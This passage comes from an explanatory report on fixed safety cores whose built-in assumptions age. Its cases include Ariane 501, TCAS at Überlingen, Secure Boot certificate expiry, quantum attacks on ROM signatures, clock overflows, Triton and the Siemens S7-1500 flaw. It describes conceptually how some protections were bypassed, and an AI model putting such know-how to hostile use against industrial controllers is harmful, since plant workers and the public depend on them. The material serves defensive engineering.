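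The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that one could replace the other. The backup stopped 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare can take over, and the Board found that the Ariane programme had considered only random hardware faults. Here the rule shut down two healthy units. The active one sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements and steered sharply to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces then broke up the rocket.

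The shutdown rule is the part of Ariane 5 most like a safety core, and it did what its specification required. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. As a result, nobody tested the unit on that trajectory, and simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for the unit. When investigators later ran the real software with the real trajectory, the failure recurred.

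The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers state every restriction on the use of such equipment, so that reviewers can compare the restrictions with the planned mission. Stating them is particularly important for a frozen core, because its owners cannot adapt it to new conditions and have to know when to stop using it. Similarly, the 747 control laws in the Boeing 777 are safe to reuse only if the newer aircraft stays within the conditions they assume.

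### TCAS II and the pilots who do not obey

A safety system's model of the world may also include people. Large passenger aircraft must carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

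TCAS predicts the aircraft's path by assuming that the pilot follows its instructions. Its model of a climb has the pilot reacting within five seconds, accelerating upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity and reaching a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. But Chabert and Drévillon (2008) report in *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* that about 20% of pilots in European airspace did not respond at all, and that the responses of the rest varied greatly. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar report in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* that most pilots around Boston failed to respond promptly and correctly.

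Version 7.0 of TCAS, completed in 2000, could reverse an instruction if the danger grew. However, it kept the original instruction as long as obeying it would have removed the danger, even if the pilot was not obeying. *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air traffic agency EUROCONTROL, explains that version 7.0 also could not reverse an instruction while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. If both aircraft descended together, TCAS could therefore keep telling one pilot to climb and the other to descend until they collided.

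This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began descending, their TCAS issued a command to climb, but they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS's command to descend. The two aircraft stayed at nearly the same altitude as each other on the way down and collided at 34,890 feet.

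Researchers had predicted the flaw in simulations more than two years earlier. It had also contributed to a near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, in 2001, and monitoring found eight further incidents in Europe within five years. The solution, CP112E, changed the model of the pilot. TCAS now checks whether the aircraft is moving in the instructed direction and, if it isn't, bases its predictions on the observed movement. CP112E also relaxes the 100-foot restriction.

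| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2000 | Simulations predict the flaw |
| 2001 | Near-collision over Yaizu |
| July 2002 | Collision over Überlingen |
| 2004 | European researchers propose CP112E |
| 2008 | Standards bodies approve version 7.1, which includes it |
| December 2011 | The EU adopts a regulation requiring version 7.1 |
| March 2012 | Deadline for new aircraft in the EU |
| December 2015 | Deadline for existing aircraft in the EU |

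The date of the proposal comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which tested the change, and the deadlines come from the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011). Almost 16 years passed between the prediction and the last European deadline. Chabert and Drévillon had compared 15 scenarios for introducing the new version. They considered two dates for completing the change across the fleet, December 2011 and December 2013, and thought the second was probably late. The worldwide deadline for existing units was in 2017, according to the ACAS II Bulletin's *Version 7.1 is coming…* (2012).

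The estimated risk made the delay hard to justify. Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that the reversal flaw would cause one collision every four years in Europe. Their estimate was based on only two incidents at one airline, and the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of such incidents spanned a factor of about 30. EUROCONTROL's *Collision Risk Due to TCAS Safety Issues* (2010) added newer data and included the risk from pilots who misunderstood the instruction "adjust vertical speed" and did the opposite. It estimated that the two problems together would cause one collision every 7.5 years, which was still about ten times the tolerable rate.

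The protection TCAS gives depends heavily on whether pilots obey it. In simulations of European traffic, version 7.0 reduced the risk of a near-collision to 2% of the risk without TCAS if both pilots obeyed, but only to 23% if one did. CP112E reduced the 23% to 20%. It helped more in the type of encounter it was meant for, where it prevented nearly half of the near-collisions. Version 7.0 was better only if pilots obeyed more than about 99% of the instructions. Pilots had never been that obedient, so the assumption that they would obey was probably wrong from the start, and regulators learned how wrong it was by monitoring real flights.

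### When a core intervenes too often

TCAS has another outdated limit, which mattered when an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter on 29 January 2025. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The airliner's TCAS worked as designed, but it gives no instructions to climb or descend when a descending aircraft is below about 900 feet.

NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US accident investigators' report, explains this limit. Early versions of TCAS reacted to aircraft waiting to take off, so the designers switched off the instructions at low altitude. Newer transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limit. In simulations of the accident with a newer system, ACAS Xa, a lower limit reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the position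 of the helicopter route and too much reliance on pilots seeing each other, and listed the limits of the warning equipment as a contributing factor. Engineers completed the standards for ACAS Xa in 2018, but no aircraft was using it in regular service when the report appeared.

The designers had good reason to suppress false alarms, because people switch off a system that interferes too often. If better brakes raise a to 9 m/s² in the braking example, the car needs a gap of only 65 m, but the frozen rule still requires 79 m. At any gap between the two, the core brakes even though the car could still stop in time. A pessimistic initial value causes the same problem. A core with a = 4 m/s² would be safe on wet roads but would require 128 m on dry ones, and in dense traffic other cars would keep moving into the gap.

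This can end in a crash, as it did on 2 October 2016, when a small Hageland Aviation aircraft flew into a mountain ridge near Togiak, Alaska. Its warning system alerted the pilots when the terrain ahead was within 700 feet of the aircraft's altitude, but the rules allowed them to fly as low as 500 feet above the ground in daylight and good visibility. In *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation for the investigators, Frantz (2018) reported that the system would have given nearly continuous alerts during the flight. Hageland's pilots routinely suppressed the alerts when flying low, and this crew probably did too. The switch kept the alerts off until a pilot pressed it again (NTSB, 2018). In the last four minutes, the aircraft climbed towards the ridge and probably entered cloud, where the warnings would have been most useful.

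The investigators' chairman, Robert Sumwalt, thought the pilots had no real choice. "They had to inhibit it," he said, Infotel reported. Aviation Week's *The Need For Terrain Warning Systems* describes another crash, near Juneau, in which the terrain warnings were also off.

The 700-foot threshold had never suited low flying in Alaska, so it had not become outdated. But an ageing core can gradually become just as unsuitable, as changes in the machine or its work make needless interventions more common. Operators who can disable the core may do so, as the pilot had warned during the development of Auto GCAS, and they then lose its useful interventions too.

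Some Simplex designs reduce the problem by having the two controllers cooperate. In Neural Simplex, the backup passes information to the primary controller to avoid unnecessary takeovers. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this cooperation from low-level control to perception.

### Backups that update their model

One way to deal with an outdated model is to let the core update it while the machine runs. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, developed in part by Lui Sha, whose work on Simplex appeared earlier. The primary controller, the "student", is a neural network that keeps learning on the real machine. The backup, the "teacher", is a controller based on a physical model.

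The real machine is described by x(next) = Ax + Bu + f, where f is an unknown mismatch between the model and reality. As in ordinary Simplex, the safe region is {x : xᵀPx ≤ 1}. The teacher takes over before the machine reaches the edge of this region, when xᵀPx rises to a threshold below 1. In tests on a four-legged robot, the threshold was 0.65.

The teacher doesn't use one backup rule for the whole region. In every cycle, it does the following:

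1. It puts the current state into its physical formulas to obtain new values of A and B.
2. It picks a target point closer to the centre of the safe region.
3. It solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a control rule and a small region around the target. The current state lies on the edge of this small region, which must fit inside the large one.

Solving the inequalities usually takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. The teacher runs in parallel with the student, so a recent solution is ready whenever the teacher has to take over. It keeps control for a set number of cycles, ten on the robot, and then returns control to the student. It also replaces the student's unsafe commands in the stored experience the student learns from.

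Cao and colleagues first tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with friction outside the range the student had trained on. The pre-trained network alone left the safe region, as did a version that kept learning without a teacher, but the version with the teacher stayed inside. They then tested a real robot that had trained in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s, and told it to walk at 0.35 m/s. With the teacher, it stayed within its limits from the first 15-second run. After 20 runs, or five minutes, the student walked safely with the teacher switched off. These results show that a student can learn on a real machine without leaving the safe region, but the tests were too short to show how the arrangement would cope with years of wear.

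The teacher's updates are also limited. It recalculates A and B as the machine's state changes, but the formulas are fixed. Similarly, the braking rule recalculates the gap for the car's current speed but still assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s². The effects of a worn motor or a slippery floor appear only in the mismatch term. The guarantee covers this term only if its change from one state to another stays within a bound that the designers choose in advance. They also fix the safety limits, the matrix P and the threshold for a takeover. If the real mismatch exceeds the bound, the guarantee lapses, as in ordinary Simplex.

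The flexibility also makes the core more complicated, because the program that solves the inequalities becomes part of it. Cao and colleagues found that a MATLAB solver gave more consistent solutions than the one they used in Python, but transferring data to MATLAB would have caused delays. In the original Simplex design, engineers can do this calculation and check the result before deployment.

Later work moves some of the calculation back to the design stage. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) analyses how well each backup can recover the machine and stores the result as a "recovery profile". During operation, the system uses the profile to build a safe region for the current situation, and it can choose among several backups. In one experiment, a backup took over only about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds.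 Simulations confirmed that the method was safe, but on the physical machine the researchers had to add safety margins because the real dynamics differed from the model. Wear can also make the profile outdated, because it is computed at the design stage.

A core could go further and estimate the changing quantity. The car could measure its deceleration whenever it brakes and use the result in the rule. This would correct for worn brakes, but the core would then depend on the measurement. If a faulty sensor made the brakes seem to deliver 8 m/s², the required gap would fall to 71 m, less than under the original frozen rule. Designers would therefore probably limit the values the core accepts, for example to between 2 and 8 m/s². These limits would also be fixed assumptions. On ice, the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s², but the core could not assume less than 2 m/s². It would allow a gap of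 240 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 21 m/s.

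## Keys, algorithms and clocks with an end date

Some assumptions in an immutable safety core have an end date that designers can look up or calculate when they freeze the core. A certificate has an expiry date, and a counter overflows after a fixed number of ticks. Governments have also set dates for abandoning the signature algorithms in most boot ROMs, although nobody knows when attackers will be able to break them. Other assumptions have no known end date. For example, nobody can predict when a car's brakes will be too worn for a frozen braking rule.

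### How a key becomes part of a core

The maker computes a short digest of the program and signs the digest with a private key. The boot ROM checks the signature with the matching public key. The public key is in the ROM or in fuses, and the algorithm is part of the ROM's code, so both are fixed for the life of the chip.

The guarantee assumes that only the maker can produce a valid signature. If the private key leaks, whoever has it can sign malicious code, and the ROM, working as designed, will accept it. If somebody breaks the algorithm, attackers can calculate the private key from the public one. Expiry is less serious because the key may still be secret, but the maker stops signing new software with it.

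OpenTitan, an open-source design for root-of-trust chips, has spare keys. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the fuses have four key slots for each of two algorithms, and the ROM ignores any key marked as revoked. If a key leaks, the manufacturer can revoke it in all later chips without designing a new ROM, but this does not protect chips made before anyone knew of the leak.

### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

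Secure Boot on PCs is less rigid than a boot ROM because authorised companies can change its keys, but an expiry can still be hard to handle. The firmware keeps a list of trusted certificates and a list of forbidden ones. Microsoft can change both lists with a key enrolment key (KEK), but replacing the KEK requires the platform key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer.

Every Windows PC since Windows 8 had carried the same 2011 Microsoft certificates. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists when they expire and what they sign.

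| 2011 certificate | Expiry in 2026 | What it signs | Replacement from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the two lists | One new KEK certificate |
| UEFI CA | 27 June | Other companies' bootloaders, and drivers stored on plug-in cards | Separate certificates for bootloaders and for card drivers |
| Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The Windows bootloader | One new Windows certificate |

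PCs kept working after these dates because the firmware does not enforce them. Garrett's *Secure boot certificate rollover is real but probably won't hurt you* (July 2025) explains that this is because a computer has no independent way to check the time. If it enforced expiry dates and its clock were wrong, it might reject the driver on its graphics card, and the owner could not see the screen to correct the clock. Many Linux machines were already starting with a certificate that had expired in 2024. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reports that PCs also kept starting after the October date.

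Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a machine without the new certificates still receives ordinary Windows updates but cannot receive a new boot manager, new entries on the forbidden list or repairs to the early boot process. In the earlier notation, K(t) keeps growing for these machines, but they have lost the main means of extending M(t).

Ignoring the dates is also risky, because software signed with an expired certificate remains trusted. In July 2026, the security company ESET described 11 old versions of shim, a small bootloader that lets Linux start on PCs with Secure Boot. Microsoft had signed all of them, and an attacker could copy one onto almost any PC that trusted the 2011 certificate and use it to run malicious code at startup. Shim's developers had fixed one of the flaws about ten years earlier, but nobody had revoked the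 old copies. Some also predate newer revocation methods and don't enforce them.

Microsoft added the 11 programs to the forbidden list on 9 June. PCs typically have only 32 kilobytes for that list, and the response to a single flaw in 2020 used 10 of them, so Microsoft and its partners introduced methods that revoke all versions below a given number.

### Machines that could not take the new keys

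Most PCs received the new certificates automatically through Windows Update. Others first needed new firmware from the manufacturer, the only party that can authorise changes at the root level, according to Microsoft (2026). Dell's *Secure Boot Transition FAQ* excludes computers whose service life ended before 2026. Kundu reports in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that HP models released in 2018 or earlier cannot take the new firmware either. A user quoted in Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) said HP had removed some models from its list of supported devices because their firmware storage was too small for the new certificates.

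Some machines that should have accepted the new keys did not. On certain virtual machines, the KEK update stopped with the message "The media is write protected", according to Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026), and Microsoft had to repair both the virtual machine and its host. Windows Latest reports that, in an online question-and-answer session Microsoft held with PC makers in July, an administrator described roughly 700 HP laptops that had accepted the new certificates in the trusted list but not the new KEK. Such a machine can start newly signed software but may be unable to receive later revocations.

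Another administrator had more than 7,000 HP machines. On one model, installing the certificates caused BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, to require its recovery key because the boot process no longer matched its records. Going back to older firmware solved the problem, but would have been very disruptive across thousands of laptops. Neither HP nor Microsoft had an answer by the end of the session.

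An updated machine can also lose its new keys. Dell computers store a second, factory-default set, and an option in the setup menu restores it. Dell warns that this brings back the 2011 keys unless new firmware from Dell has updated the defaults.

Microsoft's late start on replacing the certificates made all this harder. *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (Steve, 2026), a post by a Debian developer who helps review shim before Microsoft signs it, gives the usual rule that replacement should begin halfway through a certificate's life, which for these certificates would have been around the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 and began signing other companies' software with them only in October 2025. Garrett had expected new PCs to keep trusting the old certificate for the foreseeable future, but by May 2026 manufacturers were selling some that trusted only the new ones and would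 not start older Linux installers. Debian planned to put both signatures on one copy of shim so that it would start on old and new machines.

Microsoft's update channel also faces a deadline in 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* explains that the certificates PCs use to verify its update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June of that year. A PC that has not installed the replacements by then will be unable to connect, though administrators can install the missing update by hand if Microsoft still supports that version of Windows. The 2023 Secure Boot certificates will in turn expire between 2035 and 2038.

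### The quantum threat to signatures in ROM

Most signature checks in existing ROMs use RSA or elliptic curves. With elliptic curves, the private key is a number k and the public key is the point Q = kG, where G is a fixed, public point on the curve. Calculating Q from k is fast, but finding k from Q on a 256-bit curve would take an ordinary computer about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is out of reach. A large quantum computer could find k quickly with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, which also breaks RSA by factoring its public key.

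Researchers measure the size of such a computer in logical qubits, each built from many physical qubits to correct errors. They measure the length of the computation in Toffoli gates, the operations that take most of the time. Estimates for secp256k1, the 256-bit curve Bitcoin uses, have fallen quickly.

| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,330 | 230 billion |
| March 2026, smaller computer | 1,200 | 90 million |
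| March 2026, shorter computation | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Cited in November 2026 | 1,450 | 40 million |

The March figures come from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), and the lowest gate count comes from *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026). Better algorithms alone reduced the number of gates by a factor of more than 5,000. The March researchers withheld their circuits and published only a cryptographic proof that they had them. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that others openly published a comparable construction in June, and estimates that the March design needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and runs in minutes.

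No existing quantum computer is large enough to break these keys. *Quantum Horizon* (June 2026) puts the largest machines at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and cites a 2022 estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within an hour would take 317 million. However, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) describes a design that uses atoms as qubits and needs far fewer. Its faster version would need about 26,000 qubits to break such a key and 102,000 to break 2,048-bit RSA.

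Slow designs of this kind matter more for a ROM than for Bitcoin. A thief who wants to intercept a payment has only minutes, but the key in a ROM never changes, so an attacker can spend months on it. One successful computation would work against every chip that contains the key. Breaking an elliptic curve key also takes a smaller quantum computer than breaking an RSA key, so a chip that replaced RSA with an elliptic curve to save space may be exposed sooner.

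Official deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography may fall well within a chip's working life. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that a US executive order of June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures on designated high-value and high-impact federal systems by 31 December 2031, and post-quantum key exchange a year earlier. A budget office memo from the same month calls for moving the remaining systems by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain recommends finishing a migration plan by 2028, moving high-priority systems by 2031 and moving everything else by 2035. A chip made in 2026 may still be in use in 2046, and if its ROM can check only elliptic-curve signatures, its owner must replace it to meet these deadlines.

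### Choosing a signature for the next twenty years

Engineers at the chip company zeroRISC faced this problem with OpenTitan's 32-kilobyte ROM. They described it in *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* in August 2024, just after NIST published its first post-quantum signature standards. They chose SPHINCS+, which NIST calls SLH-DSA, because its security depends only on a hash function, and cryptographers have studied hash functions for decades.

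A hash function H turns any input into a short output and is practically impossible to reverse. To sign one digit between 0 and 15, the signer picks a secret x and publishes the result of applying H to it 15 times. The signature for the digit d is x hashed d times. The verifier hashes it another 15 − d times and checks that the result matches the published value. Anyone can turn a signed 6 into a signed 7 by hashing the signature once more, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls when a digit rises. A forger would have to reverse H to correct the checksum. Each secret is safe for only one message, so SPHINCS+ combines huge numbers of these one-time keys in trees of hashes and uses the topmost hash as the public key.

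The engineers considered two other families:

- LMS and XMSS, which are also hash-based, have signatures as small as a quarter the size. But the signer must remember which one-time keys it has used, and restoring an old backup could make it use one twice, which destroys the security.
- Dilithium (now ML-DSA) and Falcon rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Their keys and signatures together take about 5 and 3 kilobytes, against 8 for SPHINCS+. The engineers thought the mathematics too new for code that nobody can change, and pointed to SIKE, a scheme that survived years of analysis in NIST's competition before somebody broke it.

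lowRISC, which manages the project, confirms that the first production chips can check SLH-DSA signatures. OpenTitan's documents do not agree on what comes next. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* names an elliptic-curve signature together with SLH-DSA, while the *Secure Boot* overview combines the elliptic curve with ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of the lattice scheme. An earlier version of the module's documentation had only RSA. The designers can keep changing their minds until they manufacture a chip, and after that its owner has whichever version was current.

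Results from 2026 support the engineers' caution about new mathematics. On 28 July, Anthropic disclosed that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a later NIST standard. The attack made the smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, and the developers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. A manufacturer that had put HAWK in a ROM while it was still a candidate could not have removed it.

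On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses. A panel of cryptographers who examined it before publication concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the current standards, it needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports. The algorithm outperforms older attacks only if designers enlarge the lattices in a way the standards do not. But the panel expects improvements soon, and Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.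 SLH-DSA does not use lattices, so the attack does not affect it.

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems in which people can replace a scheme quickly. The designer of a ROM can follow all of these recommendations except the last, so combining schemes matters more. If a ROM requires two valid signatures, a forger has to break both schemes. Pairing an elliptic-curve scheme with ML-DSA protects against a sudden classical attack on lattices, but once a quantum computer breaks the elliptic curve, only the lattice scheme is left. With ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, one scheme would still be sound if the other failed. This pair would need about 15 kilobytes of keys and signatures for each program, with about 7 kilobytes for ML-DSA-87 and slightly more for SLH-DSA.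 For a core that must last 20 years, that seems reasonable if the chip has the memory.

### The GPS week counter

Clocks can fail without any attacker. The original GPS signal gives the date as a week number and a time within the week. The week number has 10 bits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again. Each cycle lasts 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. Week 0 began on 6 January 1980, so the counter returned to zero on 22 August 1999 and 7 April 2019, and will again on 21 November 2038.

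A receiver has to work out which cycle it is in. A common method stores a base week B, often from about the time when the manufacturer wrote the firmware, and converts the broadcast number w into

true week = B + ((w − B) mod 1,024).

The formula is correct for 1,024 weeks after B and wrong from then on. If B is 1,500, the week of 5 October 2008, the formula fails on 21 May 2028. The true week is then 2,524, but the satellites broadcast 2,524 − 2,048 = 476, which the formula converts to 1,500, and the receiver jumps back to October 2008. A receiver like this keeps working through the official rollover and fails years later, on a date that only someone who knows B can calculate.

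New York City's wireless network, NYCWiN, went down when the GPS week counter returned to zero, just before 8 p.m. local time on 6 April 2019. The New York Times reported that the failure cut off some of the police department's licence-plate readers and left transport officials unable to program traffic lights over the network. Anyone could have calculated the date since 1980, and most operators elsewhere had updated their equipment in time. Newer GPS signals use a 13-bit week counter, which takes about 157 years to return to zero, but old receivers cannot read those signals.

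### The 2038 overflow

Many computers store time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A signed 32-bit number can hold a maximum of 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647, which the count reaches at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count wraps round to −2³¹, which the software reads as 13 December 1901.

The effect of the overflow on a core depends on how its code uses the time. Suppose a monitor hands control to the backup if the primary controller has been silent for more than two seconds, which it checks by subtracting the time of the last message from the current time. If the clock overflows between a message and a check one second later, a 32-bit subtraction usually wraps round too and gives the correct answer of one second. If the monitor first converts both times to 64 bits, the result is about minus 136 years. That is less than two seconds, so a primary controller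 that fails at the moment of the overflow can stay silent without triggering the backup. After the next message, both times are on the same side of the overflow and the monitor works again.

Comparisons with a stored date fail for longer. If a core checks whether certificates have become valid, and its clock has wrapped around to 1901, it will reject every certificate. Two of Microsoft's new Secure Boot certificates expire in June and October 2038, dates that a signed 32-bit clock cannot represent. PC firmware ignores expiry dates, so this should not stop a PC from starting, but a core that enforces them could treat these certificates as having expired in 1902.

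Programmers can avoid the overflow by storing the time in 64 bits, but only before they freeze the core. Owners of an existing core can at least test for the overflow now by setting a spare unit's clock to 18 January 2038 and letting the unit run for two days.

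## Keeping old controllers safe without changing them

A clock test may show that a controller will fail in January 2038, but its owner may still leave it unchanged. In refineries, chemical plants and power stations, safety controllers often run for decades without an update. They measure quantities such as pressure and temperature, and shut the process down if one passes a limit. A separate system runs the plant day to day, so the arrangement resembles Simplex with a shutdown as the backup. Most of these controllers can be rewritten, so they are immutable only by policy, but their owners have good reasons not to update them.

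### Why owners avoid updates

Industrial equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, though an industrial system can last more than 20, according to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Lecture notes from LMU Munich put the operating phase at 10 to 30 years. A controller installed in 2026 could easily still be running when 32-bit clocks overflow.

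Certification makes updates expensive. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 3, a function that acts only in rare emergencies may fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. Before changing certified software, engineers must analyse which parts the change could affect. They must verify those parts again, and at the higher levels the standard strongly recommends revalidating the whole system. Correcting a single line can therefore mean repeating a long series of tests, so the cost depends more on the size of the system than on the size of the change.

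Once an update is finished, operators have to wait for a chance to install it. NIST notes that a plant may be unable to tolerate even a restart, and that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Support may come from a single vendor, which can withdraw it if the plant installs other companies' software without approval. Some controllers also lack the memory for added security functions.

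An update may itself cause a failure, as when new certificates made one model of HP laptop require its disk-encryption recovery key. In a hypothetical example, a flaw has a 0.2% chance per year of causing an accident, and the controller has ten years of service left, so leaving the flaw alone carries a risk of about 2%. A patch with a 3% chance of causing an equally serious accident would make the plant less safe, but the patch would be worth installing if better testing cut that chance to 1%. The owner rarely knows either risk, and the risk from the flaw can rise if attackers become interested in the controller.

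### Triton and the key switch

In 2017, attackers installed malware on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Researchers named the malware Triton.

The controller's protection assumed that a plant would keep it isolated and would leave its physical key switch set to RUN except when loading new software. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* explains that safety controllers have traditionally been separate from a plant's other equipment. Engineers turn the key to PROGRAM to load software, and the controller refuses new software in RUN, so an intruder on the network should be unable to reprogram it unless someone in the plant turns the key.

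Neither assumption was true at this plant, where the safety system was connected to the operations network and the key was in the PROGRAM position. According to the FBI, the attackers moved from the office network to the industrial network and then to the safety system. Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, an early account, reported that the malware used no flaw in the controller. Schneider Electric later found that the malware had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the firmware, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*.

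An official analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) found that, once installed, the malware could change the controller's memory and run commands whatever the position of the key. Turning the key back to RUN after the malware was installed would therefore not have stopped it.

The attackers could have stopped the controller from shutting down the plant in an emergency. But they made a mistake, and the safety system detected it and shut the plant down. The US government has attributed the malware to TsNIIKhM, a research institute that the Russian government controls.

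In the earlier notation, the firmware flaw had been in V since the controller entered service. Isolation and the key had kept it in M(t), the set of flaws that outside protections make unreachable. The plant removed those protections, perhaps without anyone realising how much depended on them.

Much of the advice that followed concerned the controller's surroundings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told plants to remove the key and store it securely, to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in program mode, and to clean laptops used on other networks before connecting them to the safety network. Schneider Electric offered to analyse data from customers' controllers for signs of the malware. According to CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, the company began requiring a support contract for this service in February 2019, which excluded owners of old, unsupported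 controllers.

### A Siemens flaw that required new hardware

The Triton plant could have disconnected a cable and turned a key. Owners of Siemens S7-1500 controllers had fewer options when a flaw in the root of trust, CVE-2022-38773, became public in January 2023. As mentioned earlier, controllers in this product line share secret material.

The flaw arose because the S7-1500 used encryption where it needed signatures. A device that checks signatures needs only a public key, which can verify firmware but cannot sign it. The S7-1500 instead loaded encrypted firmware and calculated the decryption keys with the help of a separate security chip. With this kind of encryption, the key that decrypts firmware can also encrypt it, so an attacker who can use the chip can prepare altered firmware that the controller will accept. Red Balloon Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Critical Architectural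 Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* that it affects more than 100 models and that no firmware update can correct it.

CISA's *Siemens S7-1500 CPU devices* classifies the flaw as "Missing Immutable Root of Trust in Hardware". The controller's first check at startup should have been immutable but was not, and the circuit that caused the problem could not be changed to fix it.

Siemens plans no fix for the affected controllers and advises owners to limit physical access to them, for example with locked cabinets. By January 2025 it had released 38 new hardware versions with a different secure boot mechanism and was still working on others. A plant that bought an affected controller in 2022 and expected it to last 15 years would have to replace it early or protect it until 2037.

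The flaw has a severity score of only 4.6 out of 10 because an attacker needs physical access to exploit it. But Red Balloon Security notes that an attacker could install the altered firmware over a network if the target had a second, remotely exploitable flaw. The attacker would then need physical access to any S7-1500, which could be one they had bought, and keeping the target in a locked cabinet would not protect it.

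### What compensating measures can restore

A compensating measure is a protection that an owner adds outside a flawed component they cannot repair. NIST recommends such measures for old equipment that cannot support modern security controls. The flaw remains, but the measure can make one of the safety core's assumptions true again or limit the damage when the core fails.

**Isolation** restores the assumption that no attacker can send messages to the controller. If the plant needs some connection, it can install a firewall that inspects the contents of each message, which NIST suggests for controllers that cannot run anti-malware software. Isolation does not protect against a clock overflow or a wrong model of the plant. It also tends to weaken over the years, as managers ask for live data and engineers connect their laptops. NIST no longer considers an air gap (the absence of any network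 connection) sufficient by itself, because plants increasingly connect their equipment to office networks.

**A narrower operating range** can bring the machine back within the core's world model. The soldiers at Dhahran could have kept the Patriot accurate by restarting it every eight hours. But the owner has to know where the safe range ends, and sometimes no such range exists. In the earlier braking example, the frozen core assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s² when the worn brakes deliver 4. At 30 m/s, the gap it requires is 48 m too short. A speed limit of 10 m/s reduces the shortfall to about 5 m and the impact speed from 20 m/s to 6.5 m/s, but the gap is too short at every speed. To prevent the collision, the owner must also make the car keep an extra 5 or 6 m. A narrower range may also limit the damage from an attack, but an attacker who takes over the system that enforces the range can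 ignore it.

**An added monitor** can warn the owner that something has gone wrong with the core. For example, Red Balloon Security developed a tool that checks whether somebody has tampered with an S7-1500 controller. A warning prevents harm only if someone can act on it in time. The monitor should also have a source of information separate from the controller, because a compromised controller can send false reports.

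The assumptions behind a monitor can also become outdated. In January 1968, NASA tested an uncrewed lunar module's engine in Earth orbit. A routine in the guidance computer waited for a set time after ignition and then checked whether the engine was producing enough thrust. Shortly before the flight, engineers decided to let fuel into the engine's pipes later than usual because they suspected a valve was leaking. Thrust then built up slowly because the fuel had further to travel, and the routine shut down a working engine. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, recalls that the programmers could easily have lengthened the wait, but nobody had told them about the change.

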